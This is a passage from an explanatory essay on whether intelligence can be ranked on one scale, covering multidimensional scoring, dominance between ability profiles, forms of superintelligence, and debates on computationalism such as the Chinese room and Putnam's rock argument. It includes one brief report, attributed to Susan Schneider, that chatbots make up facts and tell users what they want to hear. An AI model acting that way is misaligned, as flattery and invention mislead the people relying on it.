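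*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) 2015 reply to Davis, points out that Bostrom himself offers a profile of abilities in many dimensions as an alternative to the single number. Bostrom also warns that if we learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might have a bundle of tricks for IQ questions and little else. Davis and MIRI still disagree about how fast a machine's abilities could grow, but neither needs a single scale to describe them.

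### Why no scoring model is the right one

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the fullest argument against such a scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They oppose what they call the linear model, which says we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI progresses from narrow programs that do one thing, through human-level AGI, to superintelligence.

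Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter do. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. This generality is a matter of degree, because even a very simple system achieves some goals in some environments and no finite system achieves all goals in all of them. But there are far too many goals and environments to list, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to sort them into types or weight them.

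Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like LeCun, think people seem general partly because we judge ourselves under conditions that suit us. In the deep sea or in interstellar space, nearly all our plans would fail. We also can't detect electrical fields in water or hover in place while dodging softballs. They accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible standard, but they object to measuring the generality of everything else by the tasks people happen to favor.

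Anyone who wants a single score for intelligence has to divide thinking into types of task, weight them, measure performance on each, and combine the results. The formula for combining them might give a low score to a system that is very bad at something important, even if it excels elsewhere. Suppose one such model, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

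For example, suppose a person scores 5 at each of four tasks, namely mathematics, writing, planning and handling objects. A machine scores 8, 8, 8 and 1. If Model X takes the plain average, the machine wins by 6.25 to 5. If Model Y multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which punishes very low scores, the machine gets

$$(8 \times 8 \times 8 \times 1)^{1/4} \approx 4.76$$

and the person, still on 5, wins. The list of tasks matters as well. If Model X counts grasping, carrying and assembling as three separate tasks, and the machine scores 1 at each, its plain average falls to 4.5. Nobody has changed the machine, or given any task on the list more weight than another.

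This problem would be less serious if a single faculty lay behind all the tasks, because a good model could then be designed to measure it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a faculty exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people have several more specific abilities. For instance, picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing. It may not belong in the same category as solving verbal puzzles, yet leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what human minds do.

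The claim that human abilities correlate poorly is the weak point of the argument, since people's scores on different mental tests correlate considerably. Model X and Model Y will therefore rank many pairs of people the same way, and probably many pairs of language models. The argument is much stronger for comparisons between a person and a machine, or an octopus, whose abilities may not correlate in the same way.

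### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and machine intelligence "strange". Familiarity means similarity to us, and it comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has a body, looks for food and mates. AI shares none of these traits. They expect AI to remain far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and sometimes to combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make.

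Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't conclude that a system is weak because it makes errors no human would make. An image-recognition program that labels a photograph correctly can get it wrong after researchers alter it too slightly for people to notice. Some critics have taken this as proof that these programs learn nothing about the things they label, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to experiments from 2019 in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. People also misjudge optical illusions, and nobody treats that as evidence that they lack general intelligence. If intelligence has many dimensions, a mistake that no human would make reveals only a blind spot, though on a single scale it might seem to place the machine far below us. Like Bostrom, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are also wary of reading much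 into a machine's IQ score.

A blind spot can still do serious damage. If a system has a 1 percent chance of making a wild error at each step, and any such error ruins the job, it will finish a hundred-step job only 37 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it will finish 90 percent of the time. Odd failures reveal little about a system's best abilities, but they may matter a good deal for what anyone can trust it to do alone.

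Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) as savant systems, which combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. Chatbots can write ten pages in seconds, but they make up facts and tend to tell users what they want to hear. Schneider classes both savant systems and superintelligence as "hyperintelligence". Her examples come from models of 2024 and earlier, so the deficits she lists may soon be out of date.

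Schneider's main point is that AI could become superintelligent without first becoming humanlike. People often define AGI as a system that behaves just like a normal human on cognitive tasks, and expect it to arrive before superintelligence. She calls this strict AGI and thinks it may never arrive, since developers would have to make chatbots worse at what they do best. A savant system could instead lose its deficits one by one until it was superintelligent, and anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning would then wait too long.

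That could be true even if intelligence were a single quantity. Hikers can climb a mountain by different paths and all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

### Better at every task

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions, but argues that one mind could still be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension. His example is playing center field in baseball, which takes skills such as running, throwing and hitting with power. Every major league center fielder is far better at it than Felten because they beat him at each of these skills.

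Felten uses a partial order, in which one profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The table below compares three machines with the same person.

| Task | Person | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 5 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Writing reports | 6 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Planning projects | 6 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Repairing sinks | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

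Machine A dominates the person, and the person dominates machine B. Machine C and the person are incomparable. C has the higher unweighted total, 28 to 24, but if repairing sinks counts three times, the person wins 38 to 32.

No change of weights can do that to A. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of the machine and the person, and $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$, the machine's lead is

$$\sum_i w_i (a_i - b_i)$$

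Every term is positive when A is compared with the person, so the sum is positive for any positive weights. A also wins if the scores are multiplied, or combined by any other formula in which doing better at one task never lowers the result and doing better at all of them raises it. Model X and Model Y therefore give the same result for A, even though they differ on C. Dominance also requires only an ordinal scale for each task.

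So "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning without a single scale. Machine A need not be the smartest machine, since C is better at theorems and reports. Felten's reply also does not show that a machine like A is likely. He expects machines to surpass people gradually, in more and more dimensions, with a long period in which people and machines are each better at some things.

### Who divides up the tasks?

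A reader who commented on the Princeton CITP post questioned the baseball example. The reader noted that we know what skills a center fielder needs and can measure them objectively, and asked whether we know the component skills of intelligence equally well.

Dominance doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it does depend on which tasks are listed. Suppose A's 8 for repairing sinks is the average of 10 for finding the leak and 6 for loosening a rusty nut, while the person scores 7 at both. If we list these as two tasks, A no longer dominates. When the score for a task is the average of its parts, splitting tasks can destroy dominance but never create it. Anyone who wants to deny that a machine is superhuman can therefore keep splitting tasks until a person scores higher on one of them. Leike and Hutter's result covers the extreme case, in which the list includes every computable environment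 and no agent dominates any other.

People also draw up the list from their own point of view. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that another intelligence might organize its knowledge using different distinctions from ours. A human list could then miss much of what a machine does well and be a poor guide to its mind, though the machine could still beat us at everything on the list.

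Strict dominance is also too demanding. A machine that could cure every disease but couldn't fold a bedsheet would be incomparable with nearly everyone. Bostrom avoids this by asking only for "virtually all domains of interest", and DeepMind's definition of ASI has a similar phrase. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos 2021) depicts an imaginary superintelligence that beats people in 17 of 20 domains, and a savant that beats them in two. The superintelligence's three losses would change few forecasts if they were in cooking, dancing and judging perfume, but would change most if they were in planning, learning and persuading people. Deciding which exceptions are acceptable therefore means weighting the domains by importance again. The choice of weights matters less here than in the Legg-Hutter score, because a machine that wins 17 domains out of 20 will come out ahead on a wide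 range of weightings.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as the architecture of AI differs from ours. This forecast doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale. With a different architecture, a machine's lead will probably vary from task to task, but whether people still do better at any task also depends on the size of the average lead. Suppose the lead follows a bell curve across tasks, with a standard deviation of 1. The next table gives the expected number of tasks at which people do better.

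| Machine's average lead | Out of 1,000 tasks | Out of 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 158,655 |
| 2 | 23 | 22,750 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 32 |

With an average lead of 3 or 4, the machine is better at virtually everything, but a long enough list of tasks will still contain some human victories, so both sides could claim to be right. If machines become more uneven as they improve, people will keep more of their victories. With an average lead of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, people would still win 159 tasks out of 1,000. The forecast depends on how the unevenness will change, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't offer evidence about that.

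The word "greatly" in Bostrom's definition also matters. A person with a pocket calculator is at least as good at everything as the same person without one, and much better at arithmetic. Sotos describes a similar combination of a person and savant software, which dominates an ordinary person but which nobody would call a superintelligence. To exclude such cases, we need to know how far ahead a system is, and in how many domains. We can often measure a lead within one domain by comparing the time taken or the share of games won, but there is no common unit for comparing a two-hour lead in writing with a ten-game lead in chess.

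### Larger than a human

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, April 1, 2017) parodies seven arguments against superhuman AI by replacing intelligence with size. One of the seven closely resembles Kelly's. Garfinkel and colleagues write that nobody can say what "human-level largeness" means, because it could refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They admit that lamp posts already exceed people in narrow dimensions, but argue that because there are infinitely many metrics for largeness, any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some and smaller on others.

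A cargo ship is larger than a person, even though nobody has settled on the right metric for size. This comparison counts against the argument that no machine could surpass people simply because intelligence has many dimensions. It doesn't show that intelligence resembles size in other ways. We can list the main dimensions of size and measure each with a ruler or a scale, and they tend to increase together when a builder adds more steel. It is disputed whether all of a machine's abilities increase together when developers add more computing power.

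Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, no longer treat intelligence as a single scale. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* answers "No". They agree with the critique, cite Davis as an example, and accept that progress may run into bottlenecks. But they reply that a clear gap separates people from chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between machines and people.

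AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* first proposes that AGI will have arrived when we can no longer find any way in which AI is less capable than people. It then concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than humans in very specific ways, but argues that this has stopped mattering. People irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive because people let them. This reply differs from Felten's because people do not dominate chimpanzees. It compares what the two species can bring about, so it holds even if chimpanzees are better at a few tasks. The same argument applies to Kelly's squirrels, which may be better at remembering acorns, because people decide whether to cut down the woods.

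For anyone worried about danger, this is a better test than dominance. But it rests largely on one case, and the existence of one such gap doesn't show that there is room for another. Davis points out that brains grew enormously before humans appeared without giving any animal comparable power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse. MIRI replies that the routes to superintelligence Bostrom describes would produce much larger differences than the one between elephants and mice.

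The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped work out the argument in AGI Friday, still disagrees with part of it. He expects even very skilled AI systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and actually harm their own interests. They will learn to avoid situations they handle badly, as people learn to turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system that attempts something very big will run into tasks it is bad at. He thinks a catastrophe is still possible, but that it would look weirder than the usual story, in which the AI smoothly solves every problem it meets.

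### Is there anything above people except speed and memory?

The replies so far assume that machines could think better than people, without explaining in what way. *Superintelligence 5*, notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the question to baking. One baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence correspond to these three ways of being better.

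- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, as Pablo explains in *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current system across many very general domains, in the words of *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo.
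- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, according to *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, qualitatively much more intelligent.

Davis is unimpressed by speed because running faster only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do whatever B does by taking ten times as long. MIRI answers that saving time is the advantage Bostrom has in mind. Bostrom considers a speedup of at least a million times physically possible, partly because light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals. At that rate, a machine could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis's machine A could in principle do the same thinking, but a person would not live long enough to finish it.

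Thinking is only part of most projects, though. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone could cure cancer "thinkism", since researchers also need many experiments. Suppose a project takes ten years, eight of thinking and two of waiting for experiments. A millionfold speedup in thinking cuts the eight years to about four minutes, but the two years of waiting remain, so the whole project goes only five times faster. MIRI concedes a similar point. If a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, the time and materials needed to build it may matter more than the speed of thought. A faster mind might find a way to use fewer experiments, but it would still need some.

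Numbers have a limit of their own. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence and $n$ equal workers can share the rest, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.9/n}$$

A thousand workers are 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast. This formula leaves out that extra minds can also help by having ideas a single mind would have missed.

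The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, accepts that machines may be faster and have more memory than people, but he denies that they could be smarter in any deeper sense. He therefore sees nothing distinctive in Bostrom's third form. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong thread, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, we can overcome it with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If the obstacle is anything else, he thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything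 that can be understood. He guesses that every true AI would be one too, and therefore a person.

He made the hardware half of the argument in a 2022 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*. A brain can run any computable program, apart from limits of speed and memory. If a computer can think faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Even if mathematical insight required some piece of brain tissue, that tissue would only send signals to other parts of the brain, and an artificial device could compute and send the same signals. The argument assumes that thinking is a kind of computation.

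*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence (2025)*, a blog post, argues that universality in theory reveals little about actual performance, a problem that Hassabis's definition also faced. This is correct, but Deutsch explicitly sets aside speed and memory and claims only that people could eventually understand the same things. His remedy, speeding up human brains with technology, is a bigger problem. Forecasters compare machines with people as they are now, not with people whose brains run a million times faster. If people need that technology to keep up, the machine is already ahead of them and may stay ahead until they get it.

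The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how everyone can be able to explain everything when more than a fifth of American adults are at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that a difficulty this common can't be a hardware defect and must come from what people have learned and want to learn. A friend of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, although nothing in his brain prevents him. This explanation is hard to refute, and it makes universality less informative, because someone could be able to understand quantum computing in Deutsch's sense and never come close to understanding it.

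Other critics distinguish following a procedure from understanding it. A commenter in the *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* thread imagines explaining advanced physics to his kindergarten self. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols, but he wouldn't know why he was doing it and couldn't work out a step he had forgotten. Paper and computers might help adults in the same limited way. Schneider notes that human working memory holds only about three to seven items. If an explanation depended on seeing at once how fifty things affect one another, a person could write down all fifty and still not grasp it. Deutsch could answer that people handle complexity by finding simpler concepts, as chemists do when they talk about acids without tracking every atom. Whether a simpler concept always exists is an open question.

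Better thinking can also mean a better method. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes about 500,000 checks on average if someone reads the names one by one. It takes about 20 if they open the list in the middle, discard the wrong half and repeat. Someone using the first method would have to read 25,000 times as fast to keep up, and about 17 million times as fast if the list had a billion names. No fixed increase in speed therefore equals the advantage of a better method. A machine that kept finding such methods could fairly be called better in quality, at least until people learned the methods from it.

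Deutsch has no quarrel with that, because a child can learn to search by halves. He and Rees disagree only about whether some ideas would stay beyond people after any amount of teaching and extra memory. No one can settle this by giving an example of such an idea, since anyone who understood it well enough to present it would show that it was not beyond people. But Deutsch is too quick to call the possibility supernatural, since calculus is beyond a cat and is not supernatural. He would reply that people have crossed a threshold that cats have not, and that there are no further levels beyond it, though he offers this as a conjecture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence.

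Even if Deutsch is right, a machine could outperform people at every task with a deadline just by being faster. An explanation that took a person 115 years to follow would still be within human reach in his sense, even though nobody would live long enough to finish it.

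## Is thinking a kind of computation?

Deutsch's argument assumes computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. If this view is false, a computer might never think, however good its programs. Critics of computationalism disagree about whether a computer that doesn't think could still outperform people at every task.

### What computationalists claim

According to *The Computational Theory of Mind* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computationalists hold that the mind is literally a computing system. On their view, reasoning, deciding and perceiving consist of steps that follow rules, and the brain's materials matter only because they carry out those steps. They don't usually claim that the brain is a general-purpose computer that can be loaded with new programs, and they don't think it works exactly like a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory and does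 one thing at a time.

Many people who hold that thinking is computation make the stronger claim that running the right program is enough to have a mind, whatever the program runs on. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, calls this "strong AI" and tries to refute it. He does not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

Turing's machines of 1936 prepared the way for computationalism, since he modeled them on a person with limited memory and perception who calculates with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that circuits of highly simplified neurons could perform logical operations, which suggested that the brain might be a machine of this kind. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic, and one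 of its proofs was simpler than the original.

In 1967, Hilary Putnam developed the view that thinking is computation into a philosophical theory, now known as functionalism. He proposed that a state is pain because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it leads to in combination with other states. The rules of an abstract machine specify such roles exactly, and states of many different materials can fill them. Behaviorists at the time instead identified each mental state with a tendency to behave in a certain way. But a single belief has no typical behavior of its own, since someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Other philosophers identified mental states with brain states. Putnam objected that a Martian made of silicon might feel pain without having anything like a human brain.

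Computationalism also offered a way to explain how a physical object can reason. Anyone can infer "Q" from "P or Q" and "not P" without knowing what the letters stand for. A machine that follows this rule needs to detect only the shapes of the symbols, yet it will never go from true premises to a false conclusion. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the mind is this kind of machine, with symbols in the brain instead of letters on paper. By the 1960s and 1970s, computationalism was the standard view in cognitive science.

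### Consciousness, understanding and performance

A chess program can beat the world champion, but it may not know that chess is a game or what winning is, and it probably feels nothing when it wins. Performance (what a system can do), understanding (grasping what its symbols mean) and consciousness (having experiences) are separate matters.

Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. Seth, a neuroscientist, takes intelligence to be what a system can do and adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of it. For consciousness, he follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Forecasts of superintelligence concern performance, so an objection about understanding or consciousness affects them only if a machine needs one or the other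 to perform well.

### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer using stored information about restaurants, and supporters of strong AI concluded that it understood the story.

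Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules specify which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either. He adds that it has no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he has of German.

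Fodor's point is that rules that ignore meaning can still lead from truths to truths. But because the rules ignore meaning, someone can follow them without learning what anything means.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle himself need not understand it, just as a single neuron need not understand English. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He argues that he would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

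Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, compares Searle's Chinese room to a computer that runs two programs at once. Searle's brain has one pattern of causes and effects, and the marks on paper have another. Chalmers thinks we should therefore expect two minds, so asking Searle whether he understands Chinese is asking the wrong mind. This reply also seems to cover the version in which Searle memorizes everything, because one program can run inside another.

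Chalmers is right that Searle can't settle the question by examining his own mind. But Chalmers expects a second mind only because he finds it plausible that the right pattern of causes is enough to produce one, which Searle denies. Searle says the systems reply begs the question, and his opponents can fairly say the same of his argument.

His story also makes the process seem much simpler than it would be. Suppose producing one word of an answer takes 100 billion arithmetic steps, a modest figure for a large language model. Someone doing one step per second without a break would need about 3,200 years per word. Our intuitions about a man with a rulebook may be a poor guide to a process of that size.

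In the robot reply, the program controls a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* points out that this reply fits well with the theory that words get their meaning from causal contact with things. For example, "hamburger" would mean hamburgers partly because speakers have dealt with actual hamburgers, which the man in the room never does. Searle answers that the reply already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands out move the legs. He doesn't know this and still understands nothing. This second answer is no stronger than his answer to the systems reply, because the question is again whether the whole system understands. The concession is more important, because if understanding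 requires contact with the world, a program alone can't have it, but a machine with sensors might.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards people as biological machines that do. He thinks that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, which a program doesn't reproduce even if it imitates every neuron. He argues that a system of water pipes and valves could imitate a Chinese speaker's neurons without understanding anything. Other materials might have the right powers, just as photosynthesis might work with a different chemistry. But Searle doesn't identify these powers, so we can't use his view to check whether a machine has them.

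The argument assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it places no limit on performance. If a room like this designed a faster computer chip, the chip would work whether or not the room understood the design.

### Does a rock run every program?

Chalmers's reply to Searle works only if there is a fact about which program a thing is running. Putnam, who had turned against his own theory, argued in 1988 that there is no such fact. He claimed that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Searle argued similarly in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar.

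Putnam used finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A rock's molecules are always moving and its surroundings keep changing, so over three minutes it is never in exactly the same state twice. Let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ stand for all the states it passes through in the first, second and third minutes. The table matches these with two different machines.

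| Minute | Rock | Blinking lamp | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $r_1$ | On | Green |
| Second | $r_2$ | Off | Yellow |
| Third | $r_3$ | On | Red |

The rock can be treated as a blinking lamp if "on" means "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and "off" means "$r_2$", because every change in the rock then matches a change in the lamp. The same method works for the traffic light and for any other machine, including one that goes through the states of a human mind. So either running the right program isn't enough for a mind, or minds are everywhere, including in the rock.

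Chalmers answers that a program also specifies what would happen in other circumstances. If a real traffic light changes from green when a pedestrian presses a button, it would have stayed green if nobody had pressed it. Pressing a button makes no such difference to the rock, because Putnam labels its states afterward to fit a single run. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the rock might have entered a state with no label.

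Chalmers then shows that this answer needs strengthening. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. If the first machine also records its inputs and has a dial with enough settings, we can label its states so that it counts as running the second machine's program, even for inputs it didn't receive.

Chalmers therefore requires the physical system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program and affect one another in the same way. A labeling trick can still make an object count as running the program, but only if each part keeps a record of the states of all the others. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long as at the start, so no real object could do this. Every object still runs some trivial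 program, such as one with a single state that never changes, but very few run a complex one. Chalmers would like to exclude even the impossibly large systems that could keep such records, though he leaves open how.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation in terms of mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes a computing system to be one whose parts have the function of processing something according to rules that don't depend on the material. Beads, voltages and neural signals could all follow the same rules. A rock's parts have no such function, so it doesn't compute. This also answers another of Searle's complaints, that by the standards of the systems reply his stomach would understand things too. A stomach's function is to digest food, which depends on particular chemicals. But Piccinini's account needs a theory of what gives parts a function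 when nobody designed them, as in the brain.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a program on a particular run. Chalmers can accept this and still deny that the system is running the program. The remaining dispute is whether events that never happen can matter to a mind. Suppose a surgeon disconnects a part of someone's brain that would have been inactive for the next minute anyway. The philosopher Tim Maudlin suggested in 1989 that this kind of change could not affect what the person experiences during that minute, although it changes what the brain would have done in other circumstances.

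A rock might match every state of a chess program during one game. This is a serious worry about consciousness, which seems to depend on what is actually happening. It makes no difference to performance, because an ability consists of what a system would do in various circumstances, and the rock could not respond to a different move. Nobody could read the rock's moves from it without already knowing the program's.

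### The steam engine's governor

Some critics accept that thinking is a physical process with a definite structure but doubt that the structure is computational. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued for this view in 1995 using a device that James Watt adapted for steam engines in the 1780s. Factories needed the engine to run at a constant speed, but its speed changed with the load and the steam pressure. A computational solution would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction, adjust the steam valve and start again.

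Watt's governor does none of this. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the valve. Their angle from the vertical, $\theta$, obeys

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \Omega^2 \sin\theta\cos\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where $\Omega$ is the spindle's speed, $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ represents friction. At a steady speed the arms settle where $\cos\theta = g/(l\,\Omega^2)$. With arms half a meter long, one turn per second gives an angle of about 60 degrees. If the speed drops by a tenth, the angle falls to 52 degrees and the valve opens. More steam then raises $\Omega$, so the engine and the arms affect each other all the time, with no separate steps of measuring and calculating.

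Van Gelder suggested that cognition may be more like this governor than like a computer, with brain, body and surroundings continuously changing one another. He and Robert Port also objected that a Turing machine specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take, whereas people think in real time. Computationalists reply that they can add durations to their models. They also point out that a personal computer is a physical object that changes continuously, but the useful description is still one in discrete steps, so continuous change in the brain doesn't prove that a good theory of thinking must be continuous.

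An engineer could replace Watt's governor with a sensor, a chip that solves the equation, and a motor that moves the valve. If the chip were fast enough, the engine would run just as steadily. This digital governor would regulate the engine as genuinely as Watt's does, but it works differently, so it wouldn't explain how Watt's works. Similarly, if van Gelder is right about the brain, computationalism is a bad explanation of human thinking, but a computer might still do the same jobs.

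Seth points out that digital approximations of continuous and chaotic processes are generally inexact. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. If an error of one part in a trillion doubles every second, it becomes as large as the quantity being simulated in about 40 seconds. A simulation of someone's brain might therefore soon diverge from the original. But a physical copy of the brain would diverge too, since no copy could match every molecule. A simulation that diverges is a poor guide to what that person will think next, but it could still think just as well.

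### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Critics often argue that simulated thinking isn't thinking, just as a simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet. One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* agrees about hurricanes but asks whether a simulated calculator adds numbers, which it plainly does.

A storm consists of moving air and water, and a computer simulating one only produces a description of where they would go. A calculation consists of getting from some numbers to others by a rule, in any material, so a simulated calculator that receives 7 and 5 and displays 12 has added them. One way to tell the two kinds of thing apart is to ask whether the result is useful outside the simulation. A person could file a tax return prepared by a simulated accountant but couldn't keep dry with a simulated umbrella.

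If intelligence means performance on tasks, most of it resembles calculation. Proofs, translations, plans and chess moves are all information, and a proof is valid no matter what produced it. Repairing a sink also requires a physical body, but a simulation could work out which pipe to tighten and send the instruction to a robot.

A simulated calculation is a real calculation, but a simulated storm is not a real storm. Consciousness is like the calculation if it depends only on how a system is organized, and like the storm if it depends on particular physical processes. People disagree about whether a simulation can understand because they mean different things by "understanding". Searle thinks a system can give the right answers without understanding them. Someone who uses the word for the ability to explain, apply and correct what one has read will think that a good enough simulation understands.

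### Can an algorithm tell what matters?

Johannes Jaeger's objection concerns performance. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he lists seven abilities that general intelligence requires: reasoning, problem solving, learning, using common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguous situations, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. He thinks only the first three can be precisely formalized, and that algorithms therefore cannot have the other four.

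His explanation begins with living cells, which must continually make their own proteins and membranes or die. A cell therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep going. Because of this goal, some things matter to it. Sugar is good for a bacterium and a toxin is bad, so it swims toward the sugar and away from the toxin, without needing thoughts or intentions. An algorithm's goals, by contrast, always come from people, even if indirectly through training data.

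Jaeger also distinguishes small worlds from large ones, an idea that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, because its rules determine in advance what can happen. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and the first difficulty is working out what the problem is. Someone who finds water on the kitchen floor might think of the dishwasher, the dog's bowl or the neighbors upstairs, but the situation doesn't come with a list of relevant facts. Jaeger, who has also developed this argument with colleagues, believes that organisms can tell what is relevant because they have something at stake. In his view, an algorithm is limited to its instructions, its computing environment and its data, so it can't go beyond them to reframe a problem.

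He accepts that algorithms may beat people at specific tasks, but writes that they "will not surpass us in general intelligence, whatever that may mean". He expects AGI, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biological laboratory.

The step from "nobody can define it formally" to "no algorithm can do it" is the weakest part of the argument. Programmers can't formally define a cat, but neural networks learn to recognize cats from examples. A learning program needs exact instructions for learning, but not an exact definition of what it learns. A system with a fixed set of basic elements can also represent new things, just as writers can use the 26 letters of English to describe things that didn't exist when the alphabet was settled.

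People do set the goals of many current systems, but that has little bearing on the systems' ability. An employee whose boss sets every goal may be far better than the boss at reaching them.

Jaeger accepts that organisms obey the same physical laws as everything else. If a computer could simulate the relevant processes closely enough, the simulated organism would treat the same facts as relevant. Jaeger would call this mimicry, but a mimic that correctly traces a leak to the dishwasher still tells the homeowner where the water came from. To show that computers can't match people, he would have to identify something organisms do that no computer can approximate, and the difference in how organisms and computers are built doesn't establish that.

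A weaker version of his claim is more plausible. An organism that has to keep itself alive gets constant feedback about what matters, and engineers may find it hard to supply a substitute. If so, AI should do much worse on open-ended problems than on well-defined ones, which people can test.

### Seth's case for living minds

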